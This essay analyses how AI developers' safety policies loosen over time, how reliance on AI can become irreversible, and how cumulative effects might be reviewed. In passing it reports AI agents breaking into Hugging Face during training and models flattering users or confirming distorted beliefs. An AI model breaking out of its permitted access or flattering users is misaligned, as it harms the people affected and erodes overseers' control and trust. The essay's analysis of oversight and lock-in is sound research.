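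The board member's image comes from Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to be free. Critics make the same argument. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) describes how a hard stop became a matter of company discretion. A promise to stop matters only when there are strong reasons not to stop, and in 2023 competition was the most foreseeable of these. If every leading developer promises to pause only when it is clearly ahead, nobody has to pause in a close race, even if all of them would prefer to. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen".

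Anthropic is probably right that a long pause by one company would achieve little if its rivals carried on, but that doesn't explain why it had to drop the general pledge entirely. It could have promised a pause of, say, 60 days, which would have given governments and competitors time to respond at limited cost.

To its credit, Anthropic explained the change openly and before it reached the levels it considered unworkable. It rejected the option of keeping the pledge and quietly defining those levels so that compliance was easy, because it considered this contrary to the policy's purpose. In November 2026, it delayed training and paused releases although no general pledge required it to. A company can evidently show restraint without a pledge, but it also decides for itself when to end that restraint.

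The dropped pledge was well publicised, but Zhu found that Anthropic left 27 of the 86 material changes in that revision out of its account. One of the 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than the basic level.

### How a breach starts to look normal

A written rule can also stay the same while people get used to breaking it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

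The joints in the shuttle's booster rockets were sealed by rubber O-rings and designed on the assumption that hot gas would never damage the seals. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had. They investigated, concluded that the damage was within a safe margin, and continued flying. When later boosters came back with similar or worse damage, they compared it with what earlier flights had survived. They came to expect damage that the design had ruled out. The night before the last launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, and managers overruled them.

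According to Vaughan, NASA's staff mostly followed their rules for accepting a known risk, and each decision looked consistent with the one before. Her explanation is disturbing because it doesn't depend on anyone being reckless.

The shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster were weak evidence of safety. Even if all the flights had been equally risky, that record would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight. The damaged seals were strong evidence of a problem, but engineers found the damage less alarming the more often they saw it.

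Nobody has shown that the same thing has happened inside an AI company. Zhu studied documents, not daily decisions. Zhu also uses a different idea of Vaughan's, "structural secrecy", in which each specialised team sees its own part of an organisation and nobody sees all the deviations together. This would explain why changelogs are vague, because people describe the changes they intended and overlook the rest. It doesn't explain why changes that weaken rules are described more vaguely than changes that strengthen them.

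The biology tests are the closest parallel in Anthropic's account. Passing them would once have caused alarm, but nearly every new model now passes. Anthropic responded by applying stronger safeguards as a precaution, which is the opposite of what NASA did. But the tests no longer work as a warning, and the company needs a new warning sign before staff start treating high scores as routine.

### Telling learning from loosening

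There is a strong argument for letting rules change. The first frameworks were guesses about systems that nobody had built, and a developer that never revised them would be ignoring its own experience. Two of Anthropic's changes loosened its rules but may have improved its policy. It originally required full assessments every three months, but extended the interval to six in 2024 because the shorter one made teams spend their time on frequent tests instead of more thorough ones. It also stopped treating an early level of self-replication as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, after deciding that the ability wasn't dangerous enough to need them.

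For the same reason, the fact that most changes weakened the rules doesn't prove bad faith. People who write rules with little knowledge tend to add extra caution, and can remove some of it as they learn. But models also became far more capable over these years, which should have led companies to tighten other rules. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an example of such tightening: the company cut frontier training off from the live internet after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it now monitors all internal use that involves tools. These are OpenAI's own claims, made in a blog post, which is easier to abandon than a framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new framework.

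Four tests help to separate learning from loosening.

A developer should state what evidence would justify relaxing a rule before the rule becomes an obstacle. It might write, "We will remove this filter if two independent trials find that beginners with the model do no better than beginners without it." A reason that first appears when a product is waiting for release deserves more suspicion. Anthropic has adopted part of this idea for its safety goals, which it will try not to lower "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Its 2026 rewrite only partly meets this standard. Anthropic gave its reasons before it reached the higher levels, but it published them on the day the new policy took effect, so nobody outside the company could object beforehand.

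**A dated changelog** should list every material change and say whether it loosens or tightens the rules. California requires large developers to publish a modified framework with a justification within 30 days, and the EU's code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a general explanation can satisfy both, and proposes requiring developers to list each change. Before the California law took effect, an average of 60% of the changes in each revision were not clearly announced. The average afterwards was 67%, but eight revisions are too few to judge the law. Publishing a redline, which is a copy with every edit marked, would be an easy first step. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 of its framework to 3.1, its redline showed all five material changes, while its written summaries clearly identified only three. Anthropic provides redlines for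 the versions just before and after 3.0, but not for 3.0 itself.

Each new version of a safety policy needs to be compared with a fixed baseline, either the first version or the last one that outsiders reviewed, for the same reason that small model updates do. Someone who read only the latest changelog in 2024 would have thought the pause pledge was intact. But comparing the 2023 and 2026 policies shows that a general duty to pause was replaced by one that applies only in special circumstances.

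At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This is better than leaving the decision to executives, but everyone involved is part of the company's own governance. An independent auditor or a public agency could approve changes that weaken the policy, while changes that strengthen it could take effect immediately.

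Outside approval would delay the correction of mistaken rules. It would also give developers a reason to write vague rules from the start, since a rule that promises nothing never has to be weakened. Critics already see this problem at OpenAI. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, argue that the framework doesn't commit the company to any particular protective practice. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". Whoever approves changes would therefore also need a say in how specific the first version is. The EU's AI Office is well placed to start, because signatories of the code must send it every framework update within five business days. It could publish its own list of what each update weakened.

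## Whether gradual change can become irreversible without anyone deciding it

A company that has loosened its safety rules can tighten them again, because the people who wrote the rules can still rewrite them. Some effects of AI may be harder to reverse. An organisation or a whole society could come to rely on AI through a long series of sensible decisions, then find that it no longer has the people, skills or bargaining power to stop. Economists call this lock-in, meaning that a situation people could once have changed easily has become very hard or impossible to change.

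### What "irreversible" can mean

People use the word for situations that differ a great deal in who could undo them.

| Degree | Who can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Costly to undo | One organisation, if it pays | An office retrains staff for work it had automated |
| Undoable only by joint action | Many organisations together, or a government | Neighbouring railways change the width of their tracks |
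| Not undoable | Nobody | The last speaker of an unrecorded language dies |

In the 1880s most railways in the American South used wider tracks than those in the North, and a company that switched alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours. The companies could still switch as a group, and in 1886 they agreed to do so. Over two days their workers moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track.

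It is also easy to confuse having little influence now with having lost the means to regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes how much effective influence people have at a given time from the probability that they will keep or recover it. Airline passengers have almost no influence over their plane, but they can choose another airline next time. It is more worrying when managers overrule an AI system every day but nobody in the office could do the work if the system were switched off. A survey of how often people overrule the AI would make that office look well controlled.

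Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation doesn't amount to disempowerment as long as people can still replace the system or change its instructions. A failure to recover by some date also doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why no realistic way to recover remains.

### An office that can no longer go back

Suppose an insurance office employs 100 experienced reviewers to check claims by hand. It starts using an AI model for the work, and with each new release it loses 10% of its remaining reviewers and doesn't replace them. To restart the old process, it would need 50 of them to handle the hard cases and train newcomers.

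| Release | Reviewers lost | Reviewers left | Can the office go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | Yes |
| 2 | 9 | 81 | Yes |
| 3 | 8 | 73 | Yes |
| 4 | 7 | 66 | Yes |
| 5 | 7 | 59 | Yes |
| 6 | 6 | 53 | Yes |
| 7 | 5 | 48 | No |

After the seventh release, the office can no longer return to the old process, even though that release removes fewer people than any before it. A manager who checked each time would have found that the office could still go back after each of the first six releases, while the margin shrank from 40 reviewers to three. At the recent pace of Claude Opus releases, all seven would take about 10 to 16 months.

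If the office loses a share d of its reviewers with each release and needs a share m of the original number to go back, it can no longer do so after ln m / ln(1 − d) releases, rounded up. If it needs half the original number, cutting the loss from 10% to 5% per release moves the point of no return from the seventh release to the fourteenth.

The office is stuck only in the mildest sense, because it could hire reviewers from its competitors. If every insurer had done the same thing, there would be few reviewers to hire, and the industry would need a joint training programme. The loss would be permanent only if nobody anywhere knew how to do the work and nobody could work it out again from records. Customers who build their products on one model version face a smaller problem of the same kind.

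The example also supports taking small steps. If the office had dismissed all its reviewers on the day it bought the model, it would immediately have lost the ability to go back. Dismissing them gradually gave it six chances to stop, though these help only if someone keeps track of how many reviewers remain.

### Why early choices stick

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how a market can become stuck with one technology without anyone intending it. In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the customers prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable to everyone as more people adopt it.

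Suppose customers choose one at a time between technologies A and B, and each is equally likely to prefer either. A customer's preference is worth 10 points, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds one point to it. As long as neither technology leads by more than 10 customers, everyone chooses their favourite, and the lead rises and falls at random. Once A leads by 11, even the customers who prefer B choose A, and B never gains another customer. On average, one of the technologies reaches an 11-customer lead after 121 customers, and chance decides which one.

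Going back is easy at first. When A's lead has just reached 11, a discount worth slightly more than one point would persuade the next B-lover to choose B. After another 100 customers, the discount would have to be worth more than 101 points.

AI could benefit from increasing returns in a similar way. As more offices automate their reviews, suppliers build better tools for it, and fewer people learn to do the work by hand. But in Arthur's model, lock-in is certain only if the advantage of being popular keeps growing. If it levels off early enough, both technologies can survive, so a profession might shrink and then stabilise.

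David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows which of its effects will be harmful. By the time people know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The insurance office might need two years to collect evidence that the model misjudges rare claims, and by then it would have lost more than half of its reviewers.

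Collingridge advised favouring choices that are easy to correct. Staged deployment follows this advice, except when harms appear only after a stage has ended.

### From lost skills to lost influence

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that something similar could happen to people's influence over society as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in six claims. The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in capability or an AI that seeks power.

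Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why institutions serve people at all. Part of the answer is that people control them deliberately, through voting, strikes and boycotts. Institutions also need people, though this is less visible. Wages have made up around 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%, so companies depend on people to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, and officials and soldiers who are willing to follow orders. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which has limited the damage they could do. They think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has seen a society without it.

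AI could remove governments' dependence on their citizens. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. AI may eventually compete with people in nearly all mental work. A government could then raise most of its revenue from AI companies and rely on automated police that never refuse an order. The closest existing parallel is the "rentier state", which gets much of its revenue from oil or similar sources and tends to be less responsive to its citizens because it needs little from them.

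Each replacement can make sense to the people who choose it. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers makes faster decisions than a competitor that waits for human approval, and may drive that competitor out of business. A ministry saves money, and a lonely person gets a patient listener. People also stop learning a skill once they expect AI to take it over, even if it hasn't yet. In the insurance example, students would avoid a career in claims review, so there would be fewer reviewers outside the office as well.

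The losses then reinforce one another. Companies can use profits from AI to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did with theirs for decades. Attempts to repair the losses can also backfire. If AI replaces most workers and the state pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes, which gives the state more power over them.

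In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state governs. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs. The researchers call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible" and think it could end in human extinction.

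Gradual change could become irreversible if it takes away the leverage people would need to reverse it. A strike works when an employer needs the workers, and a mass protest works when the police might refuse to break it up. If people lose that leverage gradually, they may notice only when they try to use it.

It is less certain that a state that depends less on its people will also become less responsive to them. Norway has a large oil income and is still a democracy, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a state needs its people less. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily, so it has lost only part of its dependence on them. The worst outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe require a nearly complete loss.

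### Many small harms and one trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another way small steps could add up. Its "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Most writing on existential risk from AI instead imagines a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system taking control.

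Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 10, and each harm lowers that capacity by one. A shock of size 4 would do no lasting damage after six harms but would cause a collapse after seven. Investigators would probably blame the shock rather than the earlier harms. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the harms include manipulation by AI assistants, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations.

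A society could lose influence to AI while its economy grew and its public services improved, so ordinary statistics might give no warning of gradual disempowerment. Accumulating harms should be easier to spot, because each one injures somebody and many would appear in incident reports. Reviewers who examined each incident separately could still miss the total, just as evaluators can miss cumulative change when they compare each model version only with the previous one.

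The arithmetic also leaves out repair. If the society repaired half of the damage before each new harm arrived, its capacity would never fall below 8, and the same shock would never be enough. The accumulative hypothesis therefore depends on harms arriving faster than people can repair them, and nobody has measured either rate for AI.

### Would people push back?

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for treating society as a passive victim. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the damage. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. More recently, unions have bargained and gone on strike over AI, and some opponents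 have tried to sabotage training data.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions and are adopting AI under different rules. If one country kept its human reviewers, it could train reviewers for the others, and together they could reverse a loss that would otherwise have been permanent.

His description of his opponents is a little unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, and they propose regulation, taxes on AI income and stronger democratic processes. But they expect limits on AI to be stopgaps. The more income a limit costs, the greater the incentive to get around it, and countries that hold back may lose economic power to those that don't.

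The history of resistance also supports both sides. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Workers later won higher wages and the vote, but employers and armies still needed them. In 2023, Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI after a long strike, which had leverage because the studios needed scripts. These successes show that resistance can work while people are hard to replace, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen once that changes.

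Resistance therefore has to come early enough and be strong enough. Suppose the remaining reviewers in the insurance office insist that the company train some new ones.

| Experienced reviewers added at each release | When the office loses its way back |
|---|---|
| 0 | Seventh release |
| 3 | Twelfth release |
| 5 | Never |

With five additions per release, the number of reviewers falls towards 50 but never drops below it. With three, the pressure appears to work for 11 releases but only delays the fall below 50. Negative feedback is a good reason to doubt that a trend will continue unchanged, but it doesn't by itself show that the trend will stop in time.

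Laws, elections and competition are the most familiar kinds of negative feedback. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although whole industries relied on them, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Affordable substitutes made that agreement much easier to reach. Reversing the adoption of AI would be harder if it meant giving up a large part of a country's income.

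Competition can preserve human review as well as erode it. If customers want a person to review their claims, an insurer can make money by offering that. This protection weakens if customers can't tell who reviewed a claim, or if companies that don't care about human review hold most of the money. Elections can correct both market and government failures, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people can still intervene. Their argument that the change would become permanent depends on a future in which voting no longer gives people control.

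Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before social unrest interrupts them, and that governments might suppress the unrest and become harder to change as a result. He also warns that societies that escaped earlier technological traps may just have been lucky. His critique suggests that a smooth, universal decline is less likely, but that permanent losses remain possible in some places.

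### Slow adoption and doubtful examples

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if the models improve quickly. Organisations have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and deal with legal liability before they can use a new technology well. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to rearrange whole buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have time to adapt, and more and more of their work to consist of supervising AI.

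If they are right, the insurance office might adopt a new release once a year instead of every two months, and would have almost seven years to notice the danger. In that time it could retrain staff, and lawmakers could require a minimum number of human reviewers. The possibility of such slow adoption is a serious objection to any forecast of rapid disempowerment.

Human oversight of AI could be lost permanently even if the change is gradual. Slow change gives people more time to react, but less reason to do so in any particular year. Societies became deeply dependent on coal and oil even though the effects of burning them built up over more than a century. Supervising AI also requires people who understand the work well enough to recognise a mistake, and an office that stops training reviewers will eventually run out of them.

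Personal use of AI faces fewer of the obstacles that slow companies down, such as having to redesign a factory. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 800 million within about a year. Using a chatbot every week is still a long way from depending on it.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis question whether harmful lock-in is common. People often cite the QWERTY keyboard as an example, claiming that August Dvorak's layout was faster and that QWERTY survived only because everyone had learned it. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found that the main evidence for Dvorak's keyboard came from a poorly designed navy test in which Dvorak seems to have been involved. A government study in 1956 had found no advantage in retraining typists to use the Dvorak layout.

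In later work, Liebowitz and Margolis separated two kinds of bad outcome. In the first, people regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew at the time. In the second, people knew of a better option within reach and still failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis think there is little evidence for the second kind in markets, because somebody can usually make money by helping people switch.

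That is good reason not to assume that every popular technology traps its users. But it doesn't rule out the kind of regret Collingridge described, in which people learn about a problem too late to fix it easily. The profit motive is also a less reliable way to restore lost political influence than to replace a bad keyboard, because a company can sell a better keyboard to each typist separately, but customers can't regain the public's influence over a government by buying a product.

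### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Direct measurements are rare. The largest, by Sharma and colleagues, examined individual users by analysing 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes inauthentic value judgements, or acts against their own values. They could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Smaller and larger Claude models sorted the conversations and rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case, the assistant might confirm a user's belief in a government plot against them.

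| What the raters found | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them in the top row. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

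The true rates could be higher or lower. People who regret following advice often don't return to tell the assistant, and the first filter missed around a tenth of the relevant conversations. The check on the ratings was also lenient. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only in severe cases.

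In a separate set of conversations, from users who chose to give feedback, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to those models, because the people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

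Users also rated the riskier conversations thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that trained each new version on such ratings could strengthen the pattern with every update, much as OpenAI did when it made GPT-4o more flattering. The study doesn't show that this happened with Claude.

None of this is evidence of irreversibility. The researchers looked at single conversations and didn't follow anyone over time. Some users who had sent messages written by the AI regretted it at once, so they could still reject its advice. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs showed no regret, but someone who still believes something when a conversation ends may well change their mind a month later.

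The definition also leaves out lost skills unless people need them to see the world accurately or act on their values. It might not cover an office whose staff had forgotten how to review claims. Sharma and colleagues describe the process in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent and structural than what they measured. To test for lasting dependence, researchers would have to follow the same users for months and see how well they managed without the assistant.

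### Do people's ideas converge?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that a feedback loop between language models and their users can fix false beliefs in place across a whole population. A model learns opinions from its users and repeats them back, and the users treat its answers as independent confirmation. The next version then learns from these more confident users.

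Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Everyone receives new but imprecise evidence at each step. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means full trust. The group can get stuck on a wrong answer when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. If the factor is below 1, the echoed confidence fades and new evidence outweighs it. If it is above 1, the echoed confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only steadily, so the earliest errors are never corrected. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the factor above 1.

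In this model, "wrong" means only that the answer isn't exactly right, so the low threshold is less alarming than it sounds. With 100 people and a factor of 1.1, the group settles on a value that typically misses the truth by about 2% of the error in one person's single measurement. The model also keeps the weights fixed, whereas Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each opinion less as the group grows.

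In a simulation, a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with different views on a controversial subject and an "authority" that read and summarised those views. After 200 rounds of consultation, opinions that had been split between two camps were tightly clustered near one extreme. The same happened on all four subjects tested. But the simulated people received no new evidence from outside. One model also played every part, so some of the agreement may reflect the model's own leanings.

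The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website. Qiu and colleagues used 837,989 conversations from 167,062 people over a year and measured how varied the ideas in the users' own messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and it should fall faster after the site switches to a new model version trained on more recent human data.

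The results were mixed. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three version changes with data, but for the last GPT-3.5 version only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant fall. A further analysis of the most active 1% of users found a decline on all six measures, but only two of the declines were significant, and the decline on the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

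A sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch is better evidence that the switch had an effect than a slow decline is, because most other influences change smoothly. It still doesn't show why the users' messages became less varied. People may have found that a new version was good at particular tasks and asked for those more often. What people type can also change while their beliefs stay the same.

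The study falls well short of showing lock-in, and Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. A year of data can't show that a loss of variety is permanent, and the rise among GPT-3.5 users suggests that variety can also grow. The researchers propose randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. To test reversibility, they would also have to turn the alterations off and keep tracking those users to see whether their ideas become more varied again.

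## Checking for effects that accumulate and cannot be undone

An insurance office can lose its last way of returning to manual work after a routine release, so a review prompted only by unusual releases would miss the loss. Somebody has to check the accumulated effects on a fixed date, even if nothing seems to have happened. Environmental law has tried to control this kind of gradual damage for almost fifty years, with mixed results.

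### Cumulative impacts in American law

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, US federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In *Part 1508* of its 1978 regulations under the act, the White House Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to add a project's effects to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, no matter who carried them out. The council warned that harm can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time". For example, if each permit lets a builder fill 1% of the remaining marsh, 50 permits remove about 40% of it.

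For almost two decades, agencies had no official instructions for this analysis. Most wrote a few vague and speculative paragraphs, and some wrote nothing. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997) offered principles, steps and methods but added no requirements.

Agencies often lost when opponents challenged these analyses in court. Smith's *Cumulative Impact Assessment under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2007) examined 25 opinions from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and found that agencies had a "very poor track record" in such cases. In one case, summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Great Basin Mine Watch v. Hankins* (2006), the court found the cumulative analyses for two gold-mining permits unlawful. According to an opinion published by FindLaw, the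 Ninth Circuit objected that agencies had described their own project's direct effects on a small area and mentioned other projects without estimating the combined effect.

Agencies do much better in NEPA cases overall. Hudson, in *NEPA Case Law*, counted 24 appeals in 2020, and agencies won 19 of them outright. The years and courts differ from Smith's, but the contrast suggests that cumulative effects were a weak point for them.

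Better analysis might still have changed little, because NEPA requires agencies to consider harm but doesn't require them to prevent it. An agency could accurately document the decline of a marsh and still issue the next permit.

### What remains after the 2025 repeal

The duty to consider cumulative effects has been unstable since 2020, when the Council on Environmental Quality first repealed its definition of them (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). Woolverton (2025) points out that courts had found the duty in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) itself for more than forty years. The council restored the definition in 2022 and kept it in 2024, but removed all its NEPA regulations in April 2025. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the repeal final. The council reasoned that it could no longer bind other agencies after President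 Trump revoked the 1977 order on which the regulations were based.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) still applies, and each agency still has its own procedures. But according to WilmerHale's *Federal Agencies Issue New NEPA Procedures in Response to Executive Order 14154* (2025), most of the new procedures contain no instruction to consider cumulative effects.

The Supreme Court narrowed the duty further in May 2025, in a case about a railway from Utah's oil fields. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, explain that agencies no longer have to analyse projects that are separate in time or place, or outside their control. The railway's regulator could therefore leave out the oil wells and refineries at either end of the line. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*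 (2026), the council repeated this rule in its non-binding guidance of September 2025.

Some of the duty may survive the Supreme Court's ruling. Saul Ewing (2025) describes a Maryland court that, after the ruling, let at least part of a challenge to an offshore wind project proceed. States also have their own laws, and Caltrans' *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* (2005) describes a similar requirement in California law.

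Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, objects that agencies now ask whether they regulate an activity instead of whether they can foresee its effects. In 2018, a court made the State Department study the combined emissions of the Keystone XL oil pipeline and another pipeline, and Paterson thinks a court could no longer do so. A similar rule for AI would let each developer ignore its rivals' models and its customers' staffing decisions, so nobody would be responsible for most of the accumulated effect.

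### A review with a date and a stopping point

Even the 1978 rules applied only when an agency proposed a project. Reviews of AI should instead take place on set dates, and someone should have the power to act on the results.

As with model versions, the reviewer needs a fixed baseline, such as the last date when the organisation could do all its work without AI.

The next decision is which functions must stay restorable. Few people would want to preserve all of them, including office typing pools. A function deserves protection if its failure would hurt people before anyone could rebuild it, as with ambulance dispatch, or if other repairs depend on it, as with the ability to check an AI model without using another one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that monitors hospital reports and wastewater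 for signs of an outbreak. A country could come to depend on that system alone, although reliable monitoring may need many kinds of experts.

The reviewer can then measure how far each function has moved from the baseline.

| Indicator | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions made without human review | Record how long people spend on each decision and how often they catch deliberate errors | A click on "approve" can count as a review |
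| Staff able to do the work unaided | Give randomly chosen staff real cases with the AI switched off | Volunteers may be more skilled than their colleagues |
| Time and cost to switch supplier | Move a small share of the work to another supplier | The other supplier may not have room for everyone |
| Time and cost to return to manual work | Run part of the office by hand for a day | A planned day is easier than a sudden failure |

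Airports already test their staff with deliberate errors. Their software sometimes adds a fake weapon to an X-ray image and records whether the screener notices.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) is an early example of measuring unaided skill in medicine. It studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. A clinic that measured only examinations with AI would have missed the fall entirely.

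The level at which expansion stops has to include a margin, because losses continue between reviews and while managers carry out the decision. If an office needs m reviewers to restore manual work and loses a share d of them with each release, it should stop once the number falls below

m / (1 − d)ᵏ,

where k is the number of releases between two reviews plus the number that arrive before a stop takes effect. Take an office that starts with 100 reviewers, needs 50 and loses 10% every two months, and suppose that a stop takes two months to work.

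| Time between reviews | k | Stop when the office has fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 62 reviewers |
| 4 months | 3 | 69 reviewers |
| 6 months | 4 | 77 reviewers |
| 12 months | 7 | 105 reviewers |

The last row is impossible, because the office never had 105 reviewers. At this pace, 53 reviewers would remain at the time of an annual review and 48 by the time a stop took effect, so an annual review would come too late to prevent the loss.

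If the office stopped expanding its use of the model, it would keep using it for current work but would not cut more reviewers or give it new kinds of claims. In a single company, a board committee whose members don't earn bonuses from the savings could decide whether to stop expanding. Where a whole industry might lose a skill, the industry's regulator should decide.

### What anyone measures today

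Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. For most of them, only rough substitutes are available.

| Proposed indicator | Nearest available figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the economy, separate from labour and capital | Labour's share of national income | Whether AI caused any change |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | US Census Bureau surveys of how many firms use AI | Who makes the decisions |
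| Share of widely consumed content made by AI | Counts by individual services | Most other media |
| How common and deep people's relationships with AI are | Occasional surveys and studies of conversations | The same people followed over time |
| AI's role in courts, policy and security forces | No regular public count seems to exist | Nearly everything |

The exact wording of an indicator matters. In November 2025, the music service Deezer reported that AI had made about 34% of the songs uploaded each day, but that these songs accounted for only around 0.5% of listening. The "widely consumed" share that Kulveit and colleagues ask for was still tiny, even though a count of uploads would suggest that machines were taking over music.

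They also suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand their laws. Complexity is fairly easy to calculate, but laws were hard to read long before AI, so the measure would be informative only as a change from an early baseline.

Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to measuring delegation. In September 2025, it reported that 77% of business use through Anthropic's API followed an "automation" pattern, in which the customer hands over a task instead of working through it with Claude. That figure doesn't show whether the customer could still do the task alone.

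Kulveit and colleagues leave open where the critical thresholds lie and how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Fujimoto and Benz suggest following the same organisations over time, since a loss of control could be too subtle for a single survey to detect. An office can partly test for this loss by running a drill with the AI switched off, but nobody has an equivalent test for a democracy.

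### Rehearsing the return to manual work

Aviation has long dealt with automation making some skills rare. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots to fly several demanding manoeuvres by hand, including slow flight and instrument departures and arrivals. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the wider training rule containing these requirements would cost $274 million to $354 million and bring benefits worth $689 million.

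The training doesn't ensure that pilots practise flying by hand on ordinary flights. In 2016, the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA was not in a good position to determine how often they did so.

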